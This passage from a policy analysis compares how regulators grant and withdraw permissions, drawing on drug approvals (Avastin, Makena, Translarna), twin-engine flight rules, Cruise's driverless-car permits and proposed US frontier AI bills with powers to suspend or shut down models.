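A pending approval isn't necessarily late. In the Friends of Cancer Research data, 87 of the 110 pending approvals were less than about five years old. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that 104 of 278 approvals had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and almost 12 years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion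 in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

These delays continue. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 18 of 67 American cancer drug approvals still awaiting verification had missed their deadlines, compared with 4 of 78 in China.

### When the confirmatory trial fails

A late confirmatory trial leaves a drug's benefit uncertain, but a failed one should resolve the question. *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) examined 18 cancer indications whose confirmatory trials had missed their main goal or never been completed. By July 2021, manufacturers had voluntarily withdrawn 11 of the indications and the FDA had revoked one. The other six were still on the label, two of them with regular approval.

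One of those two was Avastin for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. It improved neither survival nor quality of life, but the FDA converted its approval because it delayed tumour growth. The other was nivolumab for melanoma, whose conversion is much easier to defend because the drug had done well in other trials, although it failed the required one.

The remaining four had come before an FDA advisory committee in April 2021, along with two more drugs in the same position. The committee voted to withdraw two of the six approvals and keep the other four until another trial had finished. The vote to keep one of them was 10 to 1. These four drugs had failed the trial that was supposed to decide their future, but patients continued to take them during the second attempt.

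The approvals that ended were withdrawn a median of 1.6 years after bad results were announced. The fastest withdrawal took three months.

### Avastin

Makers usually withdraw a drug when the FDA asks. They have contested a withdrawal only three times.

| Drug and use | Accelerated approval | FDA proposes withdrawal | Approval ends | Length of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, breast cancer | February 2008 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months |
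| Makena, preterm birth | February 2011 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months |
| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | February 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months |

The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found no gain in survival, and published accounts disagree about whether the drug still delayed tumour growth. Gyawali and colleagues list three trials in which it did, while Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe four in which it neither delayed growth nor improved survival. If Gyawali and colleagues are right, Avastin still met the standard used to approve it, which gave its maker, Genentech, grounds to defend the approval.

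After an FDA advisory committee voted 12 to 1 for removal, Genentech asked for a hearing, as the rules allowed. According to R&D World, the June 2011 hearing included a second vote, 6 to 0 for withdrawal, and the FDA then accepted written comments until August. *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval* (Karst, 2011) dates the commissioner's final decision to 18 November, nearly five months after the hearing.

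None of those steps was unusual, and each gave patients and doctors a chance to be heard. Some patients believed Avastin was keeping them alive. In PBS NewsHour's *FDA Revokes Avastin Approval* (2011), the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, called revoking the approval "a difficult decision" and acknowledged how much patients needed better treatments. Trials measure average effects, so a woman who was doing well couldn't learn from them whether she would have done equally well without the drug.

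The withdrawal also had limited effect, because Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers and doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer, at about $88,000 a year. California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer* reports that Medicare said it would continue to pay for this use. Almost ten years later, the main American cancer guidelines still recommended it. Avastin may be an exception. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes research on other cancer drugs that stayed on the market for a different use. Doctors prescribed those drugs less after the confirmatory trial failed.

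### Makena

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in 2011 on an intermediate measure and required a study to find out whether it improved outcomes. The study did not confirm a benefit, and the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020. The company asked for a hearing, which didn't take place until October 2022. In its final notice, the FDA (2023) ended the approval of Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023.

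Fortune (2023) reports that the maker, Covis Pharma, repeatedly tried to keep Makena on sale while it ran more studies. The company's case was sympathetic because preterm birth is a serious problem that particularly affects Black women, and ending Makena's approval left doctors with no approved drug to prevent it.

But being the only treatment doesn't make an ineffective drug any better. The FDA's stated reason was that the drugs were "no longer shown to be effective" and that their benefits didn't outweigh their risks. On that wording, the company had to have evidence that Makena worked, and the FDA didn't have to prove that it was useless.

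In practice, the burden was more evenly shared, because Makena stayed on the market throughout the dispute. Even a company that will probably lose gains from a long hearing if it can keep selling the drug until the end. But the dispute took up only two and a half of Makena's 12 years on the market. Most of the remaining time was spent waiting for the confirmatory study.

### Whether yearly renewal works better

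Europe's yearly renewal lets the authorities withdraw a permission by letting it lapse, but the case of Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, suggests that this eases withdrawal less than one might expect. The drug received a conditional authorisation in 2014. According to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) first recommended against renewal in 2023. The maker appealed, and the European Commission, which makes the final decision, asked the agency to reconsider. The agency repeated its advice three times in 2024. The Commission finally refused renewal on 28 March 2025 because the drug's effectiveness had not been confirmed, according to EMA's *Translarna*.

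The authorisation had therefore lasted almost 11 years through a series of one-year permissions. Translarna remained available in Britain's National Health Service even after the authorisation ended.

Ocaliva, a liver drug, received early permission in both Europe and the United States in 2016. The European Commission revoked its authorisation in 2024, which left patients without a second-line treatment, according to pharmaphorum's *Advanz Pharma's bid to keep Ocaliva on EU market fails*. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that the EU's General Court upheld the decision. In the United States, an advisory committee also found the evidence inadequate, and the FDA refused to convert the early approval to a full one but let the drug stay on sale while it considered more data. After finding further safety problems in 2025, the FDA asked the maker to withdraw Ocaliva, and the maker agreed.

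Europe acted about a year sooner on much the same evidence. It has also revoked the authorisation of crizanlizumab, a sickle cell drug, as European Pharmaceutical Review's *EC revokes authorisation for Novartis' crizanlizumab* reports. But such cases are rare. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* counts 26 cancer drugs with conditional authorisations. Two had left the market by March 2025, one at its maker's request. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* argues that these authorisations are barely reversible in practice. The paper uses Translarna as its example but predates the Commission's final refusal.

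### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the American rules in December 2022, partly because of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. An FDA advisory committee had voted against regular approval for Aduhelm, and the FDA gave it accelerated approval instead. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act made three main changes:

- The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.
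- Makers must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year.
- The FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw an approval.

The first change is meant to shorten the wait for confirmatory results, although it wouldn't have helped with Makena, whose trial had begun before the approval. It also helps with recruitment, because few patients will risk getting a placebo once they can get the drug from their doctor. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials finished sooner if they had started before approval. The early start is a plausible cause, but the finding doesn't prove it, since well-organised companies may both start trials earlier and finish them sooner.

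The FDA has since defined a trial as "under way" if it has a realistic completion date, evidence of progress and patients already enrolling. The agency can make exceptions, and it soon made one for Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025, although the company had until early 2026 to start enrolling patients in a confirmatory trial. The company had planned to pay for its confirmatory trials by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so requiring enrollment before approval might have prevented them altogether.

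RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that Pepaxto was the first test of the faster withdrawal procedure. Withdrawing it took seven months, compared with 30 for Makena. But Pepaxto's maker had already stopped selling the drug in the United States in 2021, so few patients were relying on it. The FDA hasn't yet used the procedure for a contested withdrawal of a widely used drug.

Withdrawals have become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer indications withdrawn between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since. The reform doesn't explain the whole increase, because the FDA's cancer centre had begun reviewing old approvals in 2021, and most manufacturers withdrew their indications voluntarily.

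Reports that withdrawal has become faster also call for some caution. In one analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite, the average time to withdrawal was 9.5 years for 1992 to 2013 and 3.2 years for 2014 to 2024. If those periods refer to when the FDA approved the drugs, part of the fall arises because the later drugs have had less time to be withdrawn. For example, if a drug approved in 2020 is withdrawn after nine years, that will happen too late to be included in the 2014 to 2024 average.

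### Easier and harder standards at once

The FDA has recently tightened some of its evidence standards and loosened others. In guidance issued by 2025, it said that it prefers randomised trials for accelerated approval in cancer, and that labels must describe the uncertainty about a drug's benefits. The agency also now defines "unmet medical need" more strictly, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

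Regular approval has become easier to get. In February 2026, FDA leaders announced that one well-controlled trial with supporting evidence, rather than two trials, would normally be enough for a new drug. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking beneficial in two independent trials. The supporting evidence closes some of that gap, but how much depends on its quality. The leaders had also proposed a route for treatments tailored to a single patient's mutation, in which success in several consecutive patients could lead to a broader approval.

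A company whose drug gets regular approval from the start doesn't have to run a confirmatory trial. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports on a study of 385 cancer approvals in which the share based on response rate rose from 10 percent in 2006–2010 to 42.6 percent in 2021–2025. Most of the recent approvals based on surrogate measures were regular ones. Even much stricter rules for accelerated approval might therefore not make patients safer if weakly tested drugs get regular approval instead.

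### Loosening restrictions after long use

The FDA also restricts how doctors may use some risky drugs, and it can relax those restrictions as experience accumulates. In 2025, it did so for two drugs that had been in use for years.

Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other drugs don't help, but in rare cases it causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells. American patients could get it only if someone reported their regular blood tests to a central programme. A missing report could interrupt treatment, which can bring on a relapse. In November 2024, FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer necessary, and the agency stopped enforcing it in February 2025. The FDA still recommends the blood tests, and the label still carries a warning about the loss of white blood cells.

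Decades of safe use under the programme were weak evidence for ending it, for the same reason that Doctronic's results with a physician checking every prescription are weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone. But the FDA also knew that the risk is highest in the first months of treatment, and it had stopped enforcing some of the programme's rules in 2021. It therefore had several years of experience with partly relaxed restrictions before it removed the rest.

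The other decision concerned CAR-T therapies, in which a laboratory engineers a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. These therapies can cause severe inflammation and neurological problems, so hospitals needed special certification to give them. The FDA ended that requirement in June 2025. It also cut the time patients must stay near the treatment centre from four weeks to two, and the ban on driving from eight weeks to two.

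These reactions usually appear soon after treatment, so hospitals could learn quickly how often they occurred and how to manage them. The FDA loosened the restrictions meant to control them after hospitals had gained that experience. Cancers caused by the treatment may take years to appear, and their risk was not yet well measured. The FDA had added a warning about them in 2024, and it kept the requirement for 15 years of follow-up.

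### Lives gained by not waiting

The case for early permission is that patients with a fatal disease can't wait for final proof, and some drugs turn out to work. The FDA gave early approval to HIV drugs and imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck says early approval brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. Outside cancer, *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* estimates that early approval brought drugs to market about 4.5 years sooner, and that three quarters of the indications it studied later gained regular approval.

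Naci and colleagues tested this argument on Medicare patients, who are mostly 65 or older. They estimated how long patients lived with each new cancer drug during its early-access period, compared with the standard treatment. About 179,000 patients received a drug under one of the 90 early approvals, and they gained about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each.

The gain varied widely among approvals. Three, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the total. Forty-one of the 90 produced none, and four appeared to shorten lives. About 31,000 breast cancer patients gained 1,648 years between them, or roughly 19 days each, at an extra cost to Medicare of $7.4 billion. Across all cancers, the extra cost was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

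These figures may understate the benefits, because Naci and colleagues didn't measure quality of life and assumed no gain for drugs without survival data. Even so, the figures strongly support early access for some drugs. The three best drugs provided two thirds of the benefit and made up a small fraction of the approvals, but nobody could have known for certain in advance which drugs those would be. Approving only sure successes would have defeated the purpose of early access, which is to make drugs available before full proof that they work.

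The timing of decisions is easier to improve. Breast cancer drugs that extended life spent an average of 16.3 months in early access, while those that didn't spent 36.4 months. If half of these drugs extended life and doctors prescribed each at the same rate, 69 percent of early patients would get one that didn't (36.4 ÷ 52.7). Faster decisions about ineffective drugs would reduce that share without delaying the effective ones.

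### Signs of a ratchet in drug approvals

Drugs that fail their confirmatory trials often lose accelerated approval, so the pathway is less of a ratchet than the British match threshold. Twelve of the 18 failures that Gyawali and colleagues studied led to withdrawal. The clearest exception is a later case, Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. It received accelerated approval in 2023 for children who could still walk. In its confirmatory trial, treated patients improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA nevertheless gave Elevidys regular approval for these children, citing improvements on secondary measures such as the time to stand up. It also extended accelerated approval to patients who could no longer walk.

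The FDA restricted the drug only after several patients had died of liver failure. In 2025, it demanded that the maker, Sarepta, stop shipping the drug, then allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk. The demand bypassed the usual withdrawal procedure, and parents who had fought for access protested.

Another Sarepta drug, Exondys 51, gives the best evidence of a threshold being lowered to let a product through. It aims to restore dystrophin, a protein that Duchenne patients lack. Key FDA staff thought that patients would need at least 10 percent of the normal level for a benefit to be reasonably likely, though this was expert judgement and not a formal rule. In trials the drug produced less than 1 percent, but the FDA approved it in 2016 over sharp internal disagreement. Sarepta has missed the deadline for confirmatory data, and the drug remains on sale.

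Such decisions may be uncommon. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* found problems with 3 of the 24 approvals it reviewed. The FDA had granted those three despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers, and two of the three drugs are now off the market.

Approvals also tend to expand to more patients. Of the 48 conversions Liu and colleagues studied, about 26 covered patients at an earlier stage of treatment or a broader group than before, and about three covered a narrower group. The confirmatory trial often tests the drug in the new group, so this expansion usually isn't function creep. Evidence is more likely to be missing for the original patients, who may never get a trial of their own.

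A drug can gain accelerated approval on one small trial without a comparison group, but withdrawing that approval usually takes a larger trial and years of waiting. Twenty-three American cancer approvals that began with such a trial and were later withdrawn spent an average of five years on the market. In the trials behind them, tumours shrank in an average of 32 percent of patients.

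## How permission is withdrawn, and who decides

A bank with its own money at risk can cut a credit limit overnight, but the FDA took 30 months to withdraw approval of the drug Makena against its manufacturer's wishes. A regulator doesn't bear the harm caused by leaving a permission in place, but it hears immediately from the company and users who would lose it.

### Why permission is easier to grant than to take away

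People reorganise their work around what they are allowed to do. A clinic that lets an AI renew prescriptions may hire fewer staff, and after two years it can't immediately go back to the old arrangement if a regulator asks. Withdrawing permission then does more damage than refusing it at the start would have done, even if the system has never worked well.

People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from choices between gambles that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much. Suppose a permission is worth 10 to its users and harms everyone else by 15. A regulator who compares the two would refuse it. If the users already have the permission, losing it feels like 22.5 to them, and the same regulator would leave it in place. The size of the effect varies between experiments, and experienced traders seem to show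 less of it.

An official who withdraws a permission may have to explain why they or a colleague granted it. Newspapers may report the original decision as a mistake, even if it was right on the evidence at the time and only became wrong two years later.

The burden of proof also often shifts after approval, from the company having to show that the system is good enough to the regulator having to show that it isn't. Suppose the standard is 98 percent agreement with physicians, and the evidence is 250 reviewed cases. The company can show with 95 percent confidence that the AI exceeds the standard only if there is at most one disagreement. The regulator needs at least ten to show with the same confidence that the AI falls short. With two to nine disagreements, neither can prove its case, so the AI is permitted only if the burden is on the regulator.

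### How one permission leads to another

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) asks how one decision, such as granting a permission, can make another more likely, even if you might support the first and oppose the second. In *Slippery Slope June*, a later blog version of the article, he points out that many of the ways this can happen have little to do with analogy or a gradual change in moral attitudes, which are the ways people usually imagine.

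One step can make the next cheaper. A city might refuse to pay for street cameras with face recognition but agree to buy ordinary cameras to deter robbery. Once the cameras are up, adding the software costs little, and some voters who would have rejected the whole package now support the addition. Staged access to AI models has a similar effect. A company that has built identity checks and monitoring for 50 partners can add another 150 at a much lower cost per partner.

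A first rule can also change what people believe. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh argues that people may infer from a rule's existence that the reasons for it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Which proposals they accept depends largely on what they think those reasons are. People who believe that police may search asylum seekers' fingerprints because terrorism is exceptionally dangerous have little reason to support searches for burglars, but they would have a good reason if they believed that police should be able to use any data the state already holds.

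Sometimes a middle position is too much trouble to keep. Volokh's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* notes that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test was so hard to apply. Having a physician check every AI prescription is another such middle position. It costs nearly as much as having no AI, which puts pressure on a regulator to check only a sample or end the pilot.

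Granting permission can also shift political power. Volokh's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* illustrates this with changes to voting rules, where a group that gains the vote can help pass further laws in its favour. Similarly, an approved product brings its maker customers and revenue, and both help the maker lobby for the next approval.

These mechanisms explain how slippage can happen but not how often it does, which Volokh leaves to future research. Several also work in reverse. For example, a regulator that has paid for a testing laboratory can test more products at little extra cost.

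### Longer flights on two engines

A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine has to reach an airport on the other, so American regulators long kept most such aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, measured in flying time on one engine. Since 1985, airlines have been able to qualify for longer distances under rules known as ETOPS. The distance allowed depends partly on the rate at which engines shut down in flight.

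US regulations set one rate for the worldwide fleet of each aircraft and engine combination, and another for each airline. The manufacturer must work to maintain the worldwide rate. Both rates are averages over 12 months. The last column gives the estimated chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight at the worldwide rate, assuming that failures are independent and the aircraft is always as far from an airport as the rules allow.

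| Permitted distance | Worldwide shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Airline's rate that triggers a review | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 in 52 million |
| Beyond 180 minutes (330 in the estimate) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 in 114 million |

The estimated danger falls as the permitted distance grows, because doubling the distance doubles the time in which the second engine could fail, but halving the shutdown rate makes a double failure a quarter as likely. For the shortest distance, the worldwide limit on the shutdown rate also drops from 0.05 to 0.02 once every airline has made the required improvements.

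An airline that exceeds its rate limit must look for common causes and systemic errors, and report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 30 days. It doesn't automatically lose any distance, which protects small airlines from bad luck. Two twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year log 16,000 engine hours between them, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.06, which is above every limit in the table.

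In April 2018, the FAA limited Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines to routes within 140 minutes of a diversion airport. The type had previously been allowed up to 330 minutes. Blades in these engines could crack, and the danger was greatest when an engine ran for a long time at high thrust, as the remaining engine must after the other fails. Some airlines had to reroute flights or lease other aircraft.

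The FAA acted because of this particular fault, without waiting for the shutdown rate to cross a limit. The fault also made the usual calculation unreliable, because if one engine failed, the other was more likely to fail too. An automatic rule based only on shutdown rates would not have triggered until more engines had failed. The option of a 140-minute limit also helped, because it kept the aircraft useful on many routes.

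### Cruise, and the tools California lacked

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke permits when Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, got into trouble in 2023. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that in August the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise expand to commercial service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. Instead of suspending or revoking Cruise's permits, the DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

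On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Later that month, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy cars without a driver, after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors eventually stopped funding it.

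Halving the fleet could roughly halve crashes, but it couldn't change what a car did after hitting someone. Still, the DMV's reluctance to suspend the permits in August is understandable, because blocked traffic might not have seemed serious enough to close the whole service. A regulator whose mildest penalty is very severe will probably use it rarely. By the California State Assembly's count, the DMV has acted against only two driverless car companies. The other was Pony.ai, which lost its permit in 2021 after a car hit a road divider and a sign. The DMV reinstated the permit the next year at a lower level, which required a safety driver.

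The April 2026 rules give the California DMV more ways to restrict a company's autonomous vehicles. It can now limit their number, speed and operating hours, restrict where and in what weather they drive, or require a person in the vehicle, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has fixed the problem.

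The department will also have better evidence. It used to learn about stranded driverless cars from social media and news reports. Companies must now report each one, including how long it blocked the road and whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle. They must also report total miles, so the department can calculate the number of stranded cars per mile driven.

With milder tools available, officials may cut a company's fleet when they ought to suspend its permit. No restriction on speed or weather would have been a suitable response to a company that misled investigators. Inside Global Tech notes that the new rules leave the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements unchanged. The two state agencies can therefore still make conflicting decisions, as they nearly did in August 2023.

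### Devices that make permission easier to reduce

Regulators and companies have tried several ways to prevent a ratchet.

| Device | Main cost | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry unless someone renews | Repeated reviews and uncertainty for users | Virginia's facial recognition law; conditional drug approvals in Europe |
| A lower threshold with automatic reduction | False alarms, and a reason to under-report problems | Utah's October 2026 prescribing pilots |
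| A cap on scope | Useful new uses have to wait | FDA plans for software updates; California's ban on driverless trucks carrying hazardous materials |
| An independent tester | Fees, and giving outsiders access to secrets | Federal tests of face-matching algorithms; METR's reviews of Anthropic |
| A plan for users who lose access | Keeping a substitute ready | Large US banks' plans for their own failure |

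Expiry seems to work best when few people depend on the permission. Virginia's law lapsed when hardly any police departments were using it, while the European Commission kept renewing Translarna for almost 11 years. Requiring new evidence at each renewal would make expiry stronger but also more expensive.

Automatic reduction avoids that delay but depends on honest reporting. In Utah's newest pilots, companies report severe adverse events themselves, and a report immediately ends the AI's autonomy. A company unsure whether an event was severe therefore has a strong reason to decide that it wasn't. Reports from pharmacists and hospitals would reduce this problem.

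Independent testers can also have a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so AI companies will soon have more of these testers.

A cap on scope can make people more willing to allow a first step. Volokh's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* describes an inefficiency: people oppose a measure they like because they fear what it will lead to. A physician might be willing to let AI renew blood pressure prescriptions but oppose the pilot for fear that opioids will come next. A statutory cap, which officials can't change on their own, could win that physician's support. In *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, Volokh sees constitutions as a tool for the same purpose.

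Plans for how users will cope with a withdrawal are the least developed of these measures for AI, though they address the reliance that makes withdrawal so disruptive. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers had no time to prepare. Yet the company already had a substitute for part of the service, since Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. A company could test in advance whether important customers can run on the older model for a month.

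### Model weights that nobody can recall

None of these methods works well once a developer has published a model's weights. People can copy the files and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use the model or switch it off. Websites can remove the files and a licence can forbid certain uses, but neither measure will stop a determined user who already has a copy.

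Irreversible permission needs stronger evidence than reversible permission, even for the same model. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. It produces 3 units of benefit a month and, if it is dangerous, 100 units of harm a month. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it after two months of harm, the expected harm over two years is 10 (0.05 × 100 × 2) and the expected benefit is about 69. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, so the expected harm rises to 120, which exceeds the benefit of 72.

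The developer can use hosted access as a trial and publish the weights later. The trial would catch problems that appear in ordinary use, but it would miss some that appear only after someone has removed the safeguards. Waiting also delays the benefits of publishing. Researchers can study published weights in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow, and users who have the weights can keep running the model after a mistaken withdrawal.

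### Company, automatic rule or regulator

A company is usually the first to see that its hosted model is causing harm, and it can withdraw the model within hours. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026 without an order. But every withdrawal loses the company revenue, and the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks set no condition that would force one. An automatic rule removes the temptation to wait, but it can only respond to what it measures. Regulators can act against the company's interests and consider unusual evidence, as the FAA did with the 787. But regulators can also be very slow, or act quickly on weak evidence, as the Commerce Department did in June.

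A rule could impose a short, automatic reduction after a serious incident, while a regulator with no financial interest decides when to restore the permission. A mistaken reduction would be brief, and the company would have a strong incentive to quickly produce evidence for restoring the permission.

Many advocacy groups don't want companies to have the main role. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition urged Congress to have the government set binding safety standards and require independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

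### Three bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had three substantial proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare how the proposals would work.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Representative Trahan |
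| Before release | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |

The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, a developer could not release a model without approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release it unless officials stepped in. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay good models under the MONITOR Act and miss dangerous ones under the FRONTIER Act.

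The SAFE AI Act has the broadest scope. Government evaluators would test models before both internal use and public release, and the regulator could require limits on how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power to stop a model as targeted at serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill would take 18 months to start. By comparison, OpenAI released Astra ten weeks after it first released GPT-5.6 Sol.

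The FRONTIER Act's original version, from July 2026, has the most detailed published rules for withdrawing permission. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.
- A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would need a fresh finding.
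- Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.
- The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.
- Independent testers who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Under these rules, the restriction would expire rather than the permission. They would rule out an order as vague as Anthropic says the June letter was, at least if the order was based on catastrophic risk. But they would make a restriction hard to keep in place. After 90 days, the model would return to use unless the Secretary could prove again that the danger was imminent, even if the developer hadn't fixed the problem. Under a fairer rule, the government would have to justify the first order, and the developer would then have to show that it had met the stated conditions.

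Under the July version, the largest developers would have to hire their own testers, though Congress's auditors would report every year on whether those testers were independent of the industry. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on frontier AI, but none of the three current bills would override a stronger state law.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The July FRONTIER Act used nearly the same thresholds, so they aren't unusually lenient, and the case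 against the draft has to rest on its other terms.

A power to stop a model is also of little use if the developer can't carry out the order. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a narrower July proposal that would require developers to stay able to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models.

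### When restrictions only grow

Some people worry that regulators will tighten restrictions after an accident and keep them in place even after years of safety. Volokh's *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives an example of restrictions growing in Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993, a health official said that a measure to keep minors away from cigarette machines would not lead to a total ban on smoking in public places. The health commission later banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. The official's prediction was wrong, although many people would consider the ban a good result.

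Critics of regulation cite nuclear power more often than any other case. American rules require plant operators to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even when it is already below the legal limit. Critics argue that this standard has no natural stopping point, because a plant that becomes cheaper to run can reasonably afford further precautions. A regulator also gets the blame for an accident but not for the air pollution from a coal plant that runs in a reactor's place.

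Restrictions can do serious harm. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and by the end of 2024 only 14 of the original 54 had restarted. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less and caused at least 1,280 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, though the evacuation also killed many people.

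The evidence on American costs is less clear. American reactors became much more expensive from the late 1960s, and new safety requirements after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 forced changes to plants already under construction. But Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that safety rules explained only part of the increase, and that poor labour productivity and the cost of on-site supervision also contributed. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found much milder increases in many other countries, and falling costs in South Korea, so strict regulation doesn't have to make each reactor more expensive than the last.

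American regulators have also loosened restrictions on nuclear plants with good records. They have extended many operating licences from 40 years to 60, and some to 80. Since 2000, they have increased or reduced inspections at each plant according to its recent performance. In 2015, after repeated problems at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, they placed it in the strictest oversight category short of a shutdown. They returned it to normal oversight in March 2019, after inspectors confirmed the repairs. Its owner closed it permanently two months later for financial reasons, a decision it had made years earlier.
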